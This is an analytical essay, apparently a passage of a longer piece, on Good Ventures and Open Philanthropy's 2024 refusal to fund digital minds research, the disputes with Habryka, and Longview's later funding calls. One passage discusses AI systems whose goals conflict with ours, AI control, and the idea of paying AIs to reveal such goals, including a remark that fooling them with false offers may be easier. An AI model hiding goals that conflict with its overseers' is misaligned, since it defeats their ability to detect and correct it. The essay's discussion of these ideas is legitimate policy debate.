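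Habryka also rejected the idea that a donor is answerable only for what he pays for. When Moskovitz complained that people "lay blame on me even for the things we don't do", Habryka answered, "I think that's life." He compared Good Ventures to a manager who hires too many people and ignores the company's culture, and who is to blame if the new staff ruin the company. He thought a donor who spends heavily on the growth of AI safety likewise has some responsibility for the institutions that allow people in the field to argue sensibly, and that neglecting them is an act with consequences.

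The comparison is reasonable for places like LessWrong, which AI safety researchers were already using. It is weaker for digital minds, because funding AI safety research does not obviously create a duty to study whether AI systems can suffer. Habryka thought it did, or came close to thinking so. He wrote that EAs have badly lost their way if they try to control AI systems without asking whether those systems matter morally. On this view, a donor who funds AI safety research cannot leave the study of AI moral status to somebody else.

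He also reassured Moskovitz that people tolerate billionaires who buy yachts without explaining themselves, so they could surely tolerate some unexplained grants. But Good Ventures, unlike yacht owners, more or less claims to have found the best use of its money, and critics can judge its grants by that claim.

A commenter gave a more practical reason, drawn from the history of animal welfare, not to let a donor's present convictions limit a field. They thought the most promising current projects, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, could attract funding only because EAs had earlier been willing to explore strange ideas. Other animal groups were already campaigning for chickens before EA money arrived. If that is right, a donor who funds only what he already finds convincing will tend to fund work late and add less. Digital minds research in 2024 was at about the stage where this matters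 most. However, the commenter chose a field where strange ideas had worked out well, and there must be many others where they failed.

### Blacklisting and Lightcone Infrastructure

Habryka's most serious charge was that the donors were "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared their aims, not just cutting the number of causes they funded. He concluded this because Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer recommend grants to Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety, the cause Moskovitz had put first. He based the charge on an email he had received and on what he had heard "through the grapevine".

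Moskovitz largely conceded the point in Lightcone's case. He had told Habryka that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community and had needed to make broad cuts. Habryka thanked him for clarifying this but thought the original announcement should have made it plainer. Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions had had a "chilling effect" on Open Philanthropy's staff, who had become more cautious. He had not intended this and promised to try to reduce it. He trusted Habryka's impression of the staff over his own because he did not work in their office.

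By Habryka's account, some of Lightcone's difficulties came from the staff's judgement of its projects' merit rather than from the donors. He said that during a funding request around spring 2023, after six months of delays, staff told him "out of the blue" that they would support only LessWrong at Lightcone. He had the strong sense that they thought his other projects were a waste of time and money.

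Habryka later extended the charge to most of the field. In a comment that another user reposted under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, he named ten organisations and about sixteen individuals that he believed could not get money from Open Philanthropy. They included nearly everyone he credited with creating AI safety or the rationalist community. He labelled the comment speculation, though he was "quite confident of the broad trends". For some entries he was only guessing how an application would turn out, which is much weaker evidence than a refusal.

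He also put the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, on the list, though he attributed its lack of funding to a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser replied in a separate discussion that Open Philanthropy had funded the group before and would do so again if the group had a use for the money. The user who reposted Habryka's comment, an organiser of the forecasting conference Manifest, added that Open Philanthropy had never funded Manifest and probably saw the conference's choice of speakers as a risk. He too said he was speculating.

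Habryka later claimed in the podcast interview that a grant's reputational risk now had to be obviously low. This follows partly from the higher bar that Berger had announced. If staff could not easily ask the donors about a doubtful case, they would have to guess, and the safest choice was to leave it out. A grant could then fail without Moskovitz ever hearing of it. Only the staff and the donors know whether staff really had so little contact with him.

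In June 2024 Habryka predicted that a survey of Open Philanthropy's staff would show that they expected to lose a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, and he called this a huge shift. Berger certainly agreed with "non-trivial" but thought "huge" was a judgement call, adding, "We'll see!" The exchange is some of the best evidence about the decision's wider effect, because Berger had good reason to play that effect down and still accepted that staff would lose grants they valued.

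Aceso Under Glass read Open Philanthropy's written response at the end of the episode. Muehlhauser had addressed many of the same suspicions five months earlier. He wrote that his team turns down most of what it sees, often because another funder is a better fit, and that "most guesses I've seen or heard" about its reasons were wrong. He said the team had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental matters, including whether AI could cause a catastrophe. He also called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised. That compared Good Ventures with other donors, whereas Habryka had complained that it had become less flexible than before.

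The two also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue. According to figures published later, Good Ventures gave $540 million in 2024 and other donors gave about $100 million, which makes the foundation's share about 84 per cent. But Habryka wanted to leave out money that the other donors would have given without Open Philanthropy's advice. If they would have given half of their $100 million anyway, Good Ventures' share rises to about 92 per cent (540 divided by 590). It reaches 95 per cent only if the advice led to less than about $28 million of their giving. Habryka's figure was therefore probably somewhat high, but even if all of the other donors' money is counted, which favours Muehlhauser's view, Good Ventures' refusal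 still made most of the money unavailable.

People also argued about how to describe Moskovitz's motive. In the Aceso Under Glass discussion on LessWrong, one commenter objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the claim that he had simply become more worried about his reputation. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had expressed frustration with particular misreadings while "confirming the broad strokes", and was perhaps uncomfortable with what his own words implied. The commenter accepted that reputation was part of the calculation, but argued that reducing everything to it left out Moskovitz's sense of responsibility, mostly in a way that made him look bad.

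Habryka's low opinion of Open Philanthropy may have influenced his interpretation. In the same discussion, he said he thought its overall effect on the world was bad even apart from the constraints Good Ventures imposed, though he was much less confident of that.

When one of the hosts posted the interview on the EA Forum as *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), a commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, proposed a different motive. Bouchard thought Moskovitz had cut ties with the rationalist community mainly because he considered some views in it racist and thought it wrong to support them. Bouchard suggested that people often cite reputation to avoid an endless argument about what counts as racism, but admitted to knowing little of the background and possibly misunderstanding both men. In the June discussion, Moskovitz had objected to paying for platforms for people he loathed, but he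 had not said what they believed. If Bouchard was right, concern for reputation does not explain even the break with the rationalists well, and that break says little about why Moskovitz declined to fund digital minds research, which raises no concern about racism.

### Right-of-centre grantees

Habryka's most testable claim was that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He thought this was because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied, "This is false," but gave no evidence. Habryka answered that several people at Open Philanthropy or close to it had agreed with him that it was very hesitant to fund such work, but he did not name them.

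Commenters searched the grant records for examples of Open Philanthropy funding the political right. One pointed to its support for Civita, a think tank that worked with conservative politicians on foreign aid. Civita is Norwegian, and Habryka said he had obviously meant American politics. Another cited a 2021 grant to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. That grant would disprove a claim that Open Philanthropy had never funded the American right, but it was made several years before the change Habryka was describing.

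Habryka also asked an OpenAI language model to check a list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, and it found none to a right-of-centre American think tank or organisation. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, suggested asking about the left as well. The model classed 11 of 151 grants as left-of-centre policy work, including two to groups that campaign for more housing and several for global health and plant-based food. Kaufman thought some of these were not really left-wing, and Habryka agreed that the answer wasn't very good. The exercise shows little except that most of the grants had no clear partisan leaning.

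Habryka had meanwhile softened the claim. He accepted that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, and he thought many of its staff would love to support more groups on the right but couldn't because of the donors' constraints.

Muehlhauser settled part of the dispute. He had written in his long post that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy work to "several funders", and Jason noticed that he did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He wrote that the boundaries were fuzzy and far from Habryka's description. David Mathers, another commenter, asked which kinds he meant but received no answer in that discussion.

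There was a political restriction, but it was narrower than Habryka had first claimed. He complained, with some justification, that most readers of the original post would have thought there was none. Good Ventures later announced, in the same notice that reopened digital minds, that it would consider a "wider range" of political work, which also implies that it had restricted such work before.

Muehlhauser and Habryka never agreed about the restriction's effect. Muehlhauser said his team had searched for years and had enough money for good right-of-centre proposals, but too few proposals. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy did not know many of the people who could do such work. He knew of one or two projects that had found funding, and had the impression that Open Philanthropy had been "slightly anti-helpful" to them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not been impressed by the proposals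 in those cases. The shortage of applicants does not show that the restriction was harmless, because people on the right might not have applied if they had heard that their applications were unwelcome.

Mathers later said he had no problem with Good Ventures refusing right-wing projects because it thought their ideas were bad. He thought it would be "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz refused work he did not think was bad because it might reduce his influence with Democrats. This distinction is also relevant to digital minds. Moskovitz had said he believed digital minds work was valuable in expectation, so by this standard his refusal to fund it is harder to defend than if he had thought it was bad. He would presumably reply that a donor with limited energy has to refuse some things he does not think are bad.

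### Whether the research could wait

Most people in the argument took the value of digital minds research for granted, but some doubted it. Ozzie Gooen, who took part in the June discussion, was "really not convinced" that it was needed yet. He expected little or no AI suffering before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He did not think the arrival of AGI would permanently settle how people treated digital minds, and he expected AGI to make everyone much better at reasoning about such questions. If he is right about all this, it makes sense to wait, because researchers will be able to do the work better later and still in time to use it. Gooen stressed that he was very uncertain, and that he liked plenty of other strange research.

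One reply compared this with factory farming. People could once have proposed to work out farm animal welfare after cheap meat became widely available, but by then so many people were eating it that reform was much harder. Gooen thought the cases differed because AGI would improve our reasoning. That does not fully answer the objection, because better arguments have not ended factory farming, and an industry that profits from digital minds might resist them just as effectively.

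Another participant agreed with much of Gooen's view but put the chance of little or no suffering before AGI at only 75 per cent. The participant added that "after AGI" might mean two years after it, when society was changing very fast and vast numbers of digital minds already existed. Decisions made in the short period before then, while people were still in control, could matter a great deal.

The same participant thought the research might help with safety. People could offer to pay AI systems that admitted their goals conflicted with ours, which would require some idea of what the systems wanted and whether anyone could owe them anything. A sceptic replied that an AI would suspect a trick, and that it would probably be easier to fool the system with a false offer than to convince it of an honest one. Gooen added that governments probably wouldn't welcome property arrangements for AIs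 outside ordinary law. The first participant suggested that a foundation run by people strictly committed to keeping promises could hold the assets for the AI.

The proposal was speculative, but it gives some support to Habryka's view that digital minds research is relevant to technical choices in AI safety, particularly in AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if their goals are bad. If he is right, a donor who put AI safety first had a reason to fund at least some of the research, regardless of how the public viewed it.

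Gooen's doubts show that a thoughtful person who knew the field could decline to fund it on its merits, but they are not evidence that Moskovitz did so. Moskovitz never argued that the questions could wait for AGI, though his remark that the field did not need much money at this stage is consistent with that view.

After talking with people who had dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders, an anonymous commenter suspected that some of those leaders did not want to support the abandoned areas either. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to working on such areas with a new donor, and the commenter accepted that it was more open than they had thought. The suspicion does not fit digital minds well, because Berger had said publicly that his staff wanted to explore that area.

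During its AI Welfare Debate Week in July 2024, the EA Forum invited users to vote on the wider question of whether AI welfare should be a priority for EA. The vote can show whether regular users were divided and which arguments they found persuasive, but it can't measure opinion across the movement, because people chose whether to take part and those with strong views had more reason to. Many of them had also just watched the argument over Good Ventures. Someone who voted against making AI welfare a priority might still have wanted the field to receive a few million dollars a year.

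## What Good Ventures and other donors did afterwards

On 1 October 2025 Berger wrote in a short EA Forum comment that Good Ventures was "now open to supporting work that Open Phil recommends" on digital minds. This ended the policy of not funding such research, which he had also announced on the forum. His staff had not yet decided where the work would fit among their programmes or whether to invite applications publicly. He promised to tell people in the field when they had.

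Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and "a couple other smaller areas". Berger gave the example of macrostrategy, research on which large-scale choices matter most for humanity's long-term future. For now, Good Ventures would judge all these proposals case by case. Berger attached no such condition to digital minds, so that field seems to have received the broadest permission.

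He gave no reason for the change. He also did not name wild animals, invertebrates or any other area that Good Ventures had left. His list of smaller areas was partial, so the omission does not prove that Good Ventures still refused to fund those areas, but the list gave animal charities no grounds to expect its funding to return.

In 2024, Moskovitz had given up on picking out troublesome grants one at a time. By late 2025, Good Ventures was willing to judge individual proposals again in at least a few areas. It may have had more time for them, or more trust in the staff who recommended them.

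Berger did not think any of this was "a huge update", because Open Philanthropy was working with more and more other donors. He expected to find money for the most promising proposals whether or not they suited Good Ventures. For digital minds, that holds only if some of those donors wanted to fund such research. In an earlier comment, Berger had quoted his organisation's annual review, which warned that different donors' dollars "are not fungible", meaning that staff cannot move them freely between causes. He was discussing an expansion of grants for housing and innovation policy. Good Ventures' contribution would rise only from about $15 million to about $20 million a year. Other donors would supply the rest, and what they gave for housing would not be available for research on machine consciousness.

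### A year of openness

By early October 2026, a year after the notice, there was no clear public sign of a new digital minds grant from Good Ventures. There was also no clear sign of a digital minds programme, a dedicated staff post or a call for applications at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, was an obvious place for Berger to mention a change in Good Ventures' position. He wrote about new funds, the speed of AI progress and his wish to keep betting on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics", but not about digital minds. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, listed six subject areas, none of them digital minds. This omission is weaker evidence, since staff may have drawn up the list before Good Ventures changed its position, and they wanted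 only work relevant to catastrophic risks.

Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* advertised posts in 2026 with five teams working on global catastrophic risks. None of the teams was devoted to digital minds, though a generalist in one of them could work on the subject. The advertisement also sought people to do macrostrategy research and to build "durable cross-partisan support" for AI governance. These posts suggest some activity close to the other areas in Berger's notice, but they do not show that Good Ventures has made grants for such work.

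The Digital Minds Newsletter said at the end of 2025 that Good Ventures "appears now open" to the field. Its writers were therefore watching for an opportunity, and they collect funding announcements in every issue. The early 2026 issue, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, listed none from Coefficient Giving, and neither did the June issue, *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*. The writers would probably have noticed a public call, but they could easily have missed a grant that staff arranged privately, especially if Coefficient Giving classed it as AI safety, as Open Philanthropy had classed the Montreal grants.

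A staff shortage may explain part of the delay. Coefficient Giving told applicants for the 2026 posts that its biggest constraint was "people, not funding". Each person making grants on catastrophic risks allocated more than $10 million a year on average, and many allocated over $50 million in their first year. Berger wrote in his letter that helping to create new organisations initially takes far more labour per dollar than giving more to existing ones. Someone who spent a year building a $2 million digital minds programme would give up the chance to direct at least five times as much in an established field. Moskovitz had earlier complained of a similar trade-off in the use of his own time.

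Coefficient Giving also lost people who might have led the work. In his letter, Berger names three long-serving AI strategy staff who left in 2025. One was Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about the moral patienthood of AI systems and was among the people best prepared to recommend grants in the field. He went to Anthropic in the same year that the donors became willing to fund that field. Berger called rebuilding a research team on AI "a potential priority" for 2026.

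Some of the donors' money may be reaching digital minds research indirectly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, and in 2026 MATS arranged mentoring on AI welfare. In his letter, Berger cited MATS to argue that a small early grant to the right people can shape a field for years. If he is right, the field may have lost more than the grants Good Ventures would have made during the nearly sixteen months it refused digital minds proposals. But he chose examples that had worked, and a donor who made several early bets on digital minds could have picked ones that came to nothing.

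### Longview's two calls

Other donors entered the field while Good Ventures stayed out. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy launched the Digital Sentience Consortium with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. The Navigation Fund had already stepped in to fund several of the animal groups Good Ventures had dropped. The consortium offered fellowships for researchers and people changing careers, as well as grants for applied projects, with a deadline of 9 July. The Digital Minds Newsletter describes the call as the first large-scale one specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

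Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist who leads Longview's work on digital minds, wrote the launch post. He counted only a few dozen people working on these questions full time and expected to try many approaches and see which worked. He called this a hits-based approach, the term Karnofsky had used at Open Philanthropy nine years earlier. Longview was applying that approach to a field that Good Ventures had declined to fund.

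Longview Philanthropy ran a second round on its own in 2026. Freitas-Groff's *New funding opportunity on digital minds from Longview* gave a deadline of 10 July, which Longview later extended by two weeks. According to Longview's *Request for Proposals*, initial grants for applied work would typically range from $50,000 to $2 million. A $2 million grant would be more than four times what Good Ventures gave the two Montreal institutions together. Research fellows would receive $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years, and people changing careers could apply for a living stipend for a few months to a year.

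Neither call included a total budget, and the size of a typical award is little help in estimating how much money reached researchers. Ten grants in the 2026 range could total $500,000 or $20 million. Without the totals for both rounds, nobody can say whether the new donors gave more or less than Good Ventures would have.

Longview thought the shortage of people was the main obstacle, so it offered to pay for conferences, mentoring and new organisations. Freitas-Groff said that valence (whether an experience is good or bad for the one having it) had received too little study compared with the question of whether AI systems are conscious. He was also more interested than he had been the year before in how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status or only seem to. Longview was less keen on philosophy of mind that had no bearing on such questions.

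In the call, Longview listed experiments with AI trade among the technical research it hoped to support, reasoning that AI agents were acting more independently than before. This resembles the proposal to pay AI systems that people had argued about in the comments on Berger's post.

Longview was also ready to fund the communications work that Moskovitz had wanted another funder to do, including opinion tracking, message testing and a group of experts the public could trust. It warned that excessive sympathy for AI models might block measures to reduce risk, and it also warned against refusing to accept future evidence about what goes on inside them. It preferred open-minded research to advocacy for one view, and looked for applicants who understood how digital minds relate to catastrophic risk from AI. This would not have removed every reason for Moskovitz to worry about the field's effect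 on AI safety, but Longview was clearly trying to keep digital minds work and AI safety from hindering each other.

### Whether withdrawal brought them in

Other donors did step in, as Good Ventures had hoped. Its withdrawal clearly led to new funding for the farm animal groups, because The Navigation Fund promised its money specifically to grantees that Open Philanthropy could no longer support.

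The connection is much less clear for digital minds. The Consortium appeared eleven months after the refusal, but in those months Anthropic had also hired an AI welfare researcher and given 22 of the 123 pages in its report on the Claude 4 models to their possible moral patienthood. Freitas-Groff cited those pages when he explained why interest was growing. He also wrote that he had long thought society might face critical decisions about AI sentience, but until recently had seen little practical work to do on it beyond philosophy. These are reasons to enter the field in 2025 regardless of what Good Ventures did.

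One of his reasons does allow for an indirect effect. He stressed how neglected the subject was, and said there was no particular reason why he should be one of its few grantmakers. If Good Ventures had opened a programme in 2024, the field would have looked less neglected, and Longview might have put its effort elsewhere. Or it might have entered sooner, with a large partner to share the costs. The order of events is consistent with both possibilities.

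If the withdrawal did bring in the new donors, it did so slowly, and the delay hurt researchers. The field has also probably come to depend heavily on the judgement of one grantmaker, Longview, though Longview at least wants to fund this work. The Consortium had three partners, but Longview hosted it and then ran the main specialist call the following year. An applicant whom Longview turned down in 2026 would have had few similar places to try.

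Other donors' work could also have influenced Good Ventures' decision to reopen the area. By October 2025, Longview and its partners had done some of the work that Moskovitz had hoped to share with other funders, so Good Ventures could enter with less of a burden on itself. This would fit his account of his motives well. But it is only an inference from the dates, and Berger mentioned other donors to explain why the reopening mattered little, not why it happened.

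### Reliance on one donor

Besides seeking backers for a few abandoned areas, Coefficient Giving has worked hard to depend less on a single funder. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten. By early 2026 its AI governance staff could show proposals to more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures. Berger reported in his letter that those other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before.

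The share supplied by Good Ventures has nevertheless fallen only a little, because Good Ventures was giving more too.

| Year | Total directed | From other donors | Good Ventures' approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over $640 million | over $100 million | 84% |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | over $200 million | 80% |

The percentages are rough because Coefficient Giving published all four sums as minimums. On these figures, Good Ventures' own giving rose by nearly half, from about $540 million to about $800 million, while its share fell by about four percentage points. In dollars, grantees as a group relied on Good Ventures more in 2025 than when Moskovitz wrote that he wanted less responsibility.

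The growth expected in 2026 may not change the proportions much. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, published in September, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year, but did not break the figure down by donor. If the other donors doubled their giving again, to $400 million, Good Ventures would still supply 80 per cent of the total. *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*, Coefficient Giving's advertisement for someone to lead its work with donors, gave the eventual goal as more than $1 billion a year from outside Good Ventures, which would be more than half of a $2 billion budget.

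A faster change could come from the AI companies. Semafor described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and reported an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The estimate depends on the sales going well, and nobody knows how much of the money would go through Coefficient Giving. Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic might be unusually willing to pay for digital minds research, given how much the company has done on AI welfare. But the field would still depend on its donors, and its researchers would be assessing the products that had made those donors rich.

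More donors will not necessarily make Coefficient Giving bolder either. Berger wrote in his letter that working with more of them would bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation toward increased risk aversion", and that he did not want this to stop occasional bets that seem weird. An adviser with several donors has to consider whether a grant paid for by one will embarrass the others. Moskovitz's complaint that outsiders ignore who paid for what would apply to all of them.

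Good Ventures' overall share of Coefficient Giving's money matters less to a particular field than whether any donor wants to support that field. If Good Ventures supplied four-fifths of the money but none of the funding for digital minds, a researcher in that field would depend entirely on the remaining fifth and on funders elsewhere.

### What could explain the reopening

Good Ventures may have changed its position because the subject had become more respectable, because the donors had more time, or because they had formed a higher opinion of the research. Berger would have written much the same comment in any of these cases. The reopening alone therefore doesn't establish why Good Ventures declined to fund the field in 2024, though some explanations fit the details better than others.

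If Tuna and Moskovitz had firmly judged the research worthless, they would have had to reverse that judgement within sixteen months, which counts somewhat against that view. A milder doubt about whether the work was ready for funding fits what happened. In 2024 Moskovitz thought the field did not yet need much money. By late 2025 it had more researchers, and AI developers were publishing material for them to examine. Freitas-Groff had similarly cared about the question for years before he believed that grants could do much about it. The donors could have reached the same conclusion later, without ever having thought the subject silly.

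The public climate changed after Anthropic took up AI welfare, which would explain the reopening if the donors had mainly feared for their reputation. But the research was still controversial, and Suleyman had called it dangerous only weeks before Berger's comment. A donor who wanted to avoid all controversy would be unlikely to have chosen that moment, but one who had feared ridicule in particular might well have felt safer.

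The decision to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work at the same time might suggest that the donors had become less worried in general about how their grants looked. It might also have had a separate cause, because Republicans had won the presidency since the original decision and work that could persuade them had become more useful, regardless of how it affected a Democratic donor's standing in his own party.

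Later events also fit the explanation that the donors were short of time in 2024. Moskovitz stopped being chief executive of Asana in 2025, which presumably left him more time for philanthropy. Berger wrote in the 2026 letter that Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate" its giving, but this is weaker support because it shows that the donors wanted to give more money, not that they had more attention to spare. Money had never been the difficulty, as Berger had told a questioner in 2024 that the farm animal budget would stay the same after the exits and the savings would go to other work for farm animals.

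If the only change was that the donors had more time, one might expect them to have reopened insect and wild animal welfare too, because they already knew those grantees and returning would have taken less effort than entering a new field. One possible reason they did not is that The Navigation Fund was supporting the groups through 2026. Another is that Moskovitz may have had less conviction about that work, since he had expressed doubts about insect grants but not about digital minds research. Under his rule about conviction and pain, digital minds could reopen first if his conviction had risen or he now expected less trouble from the field.

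The explanation that he did not want to answer for work he did not personally endorse is the hardest to test. Berger wrote that Good Ventures was open to work "that Open Phil recommends", which suggests that the donors were again prepared to rely on their advisers' judgement in this field. Either they had come to believe in the research themselves, or they had become more willing to fund work because others believed in it. The case-by-case rule for the other areas suggests that any such willingness had limits. For digital minds, it remains untested until Good Ventures makes a grant that the donors might have to defend.
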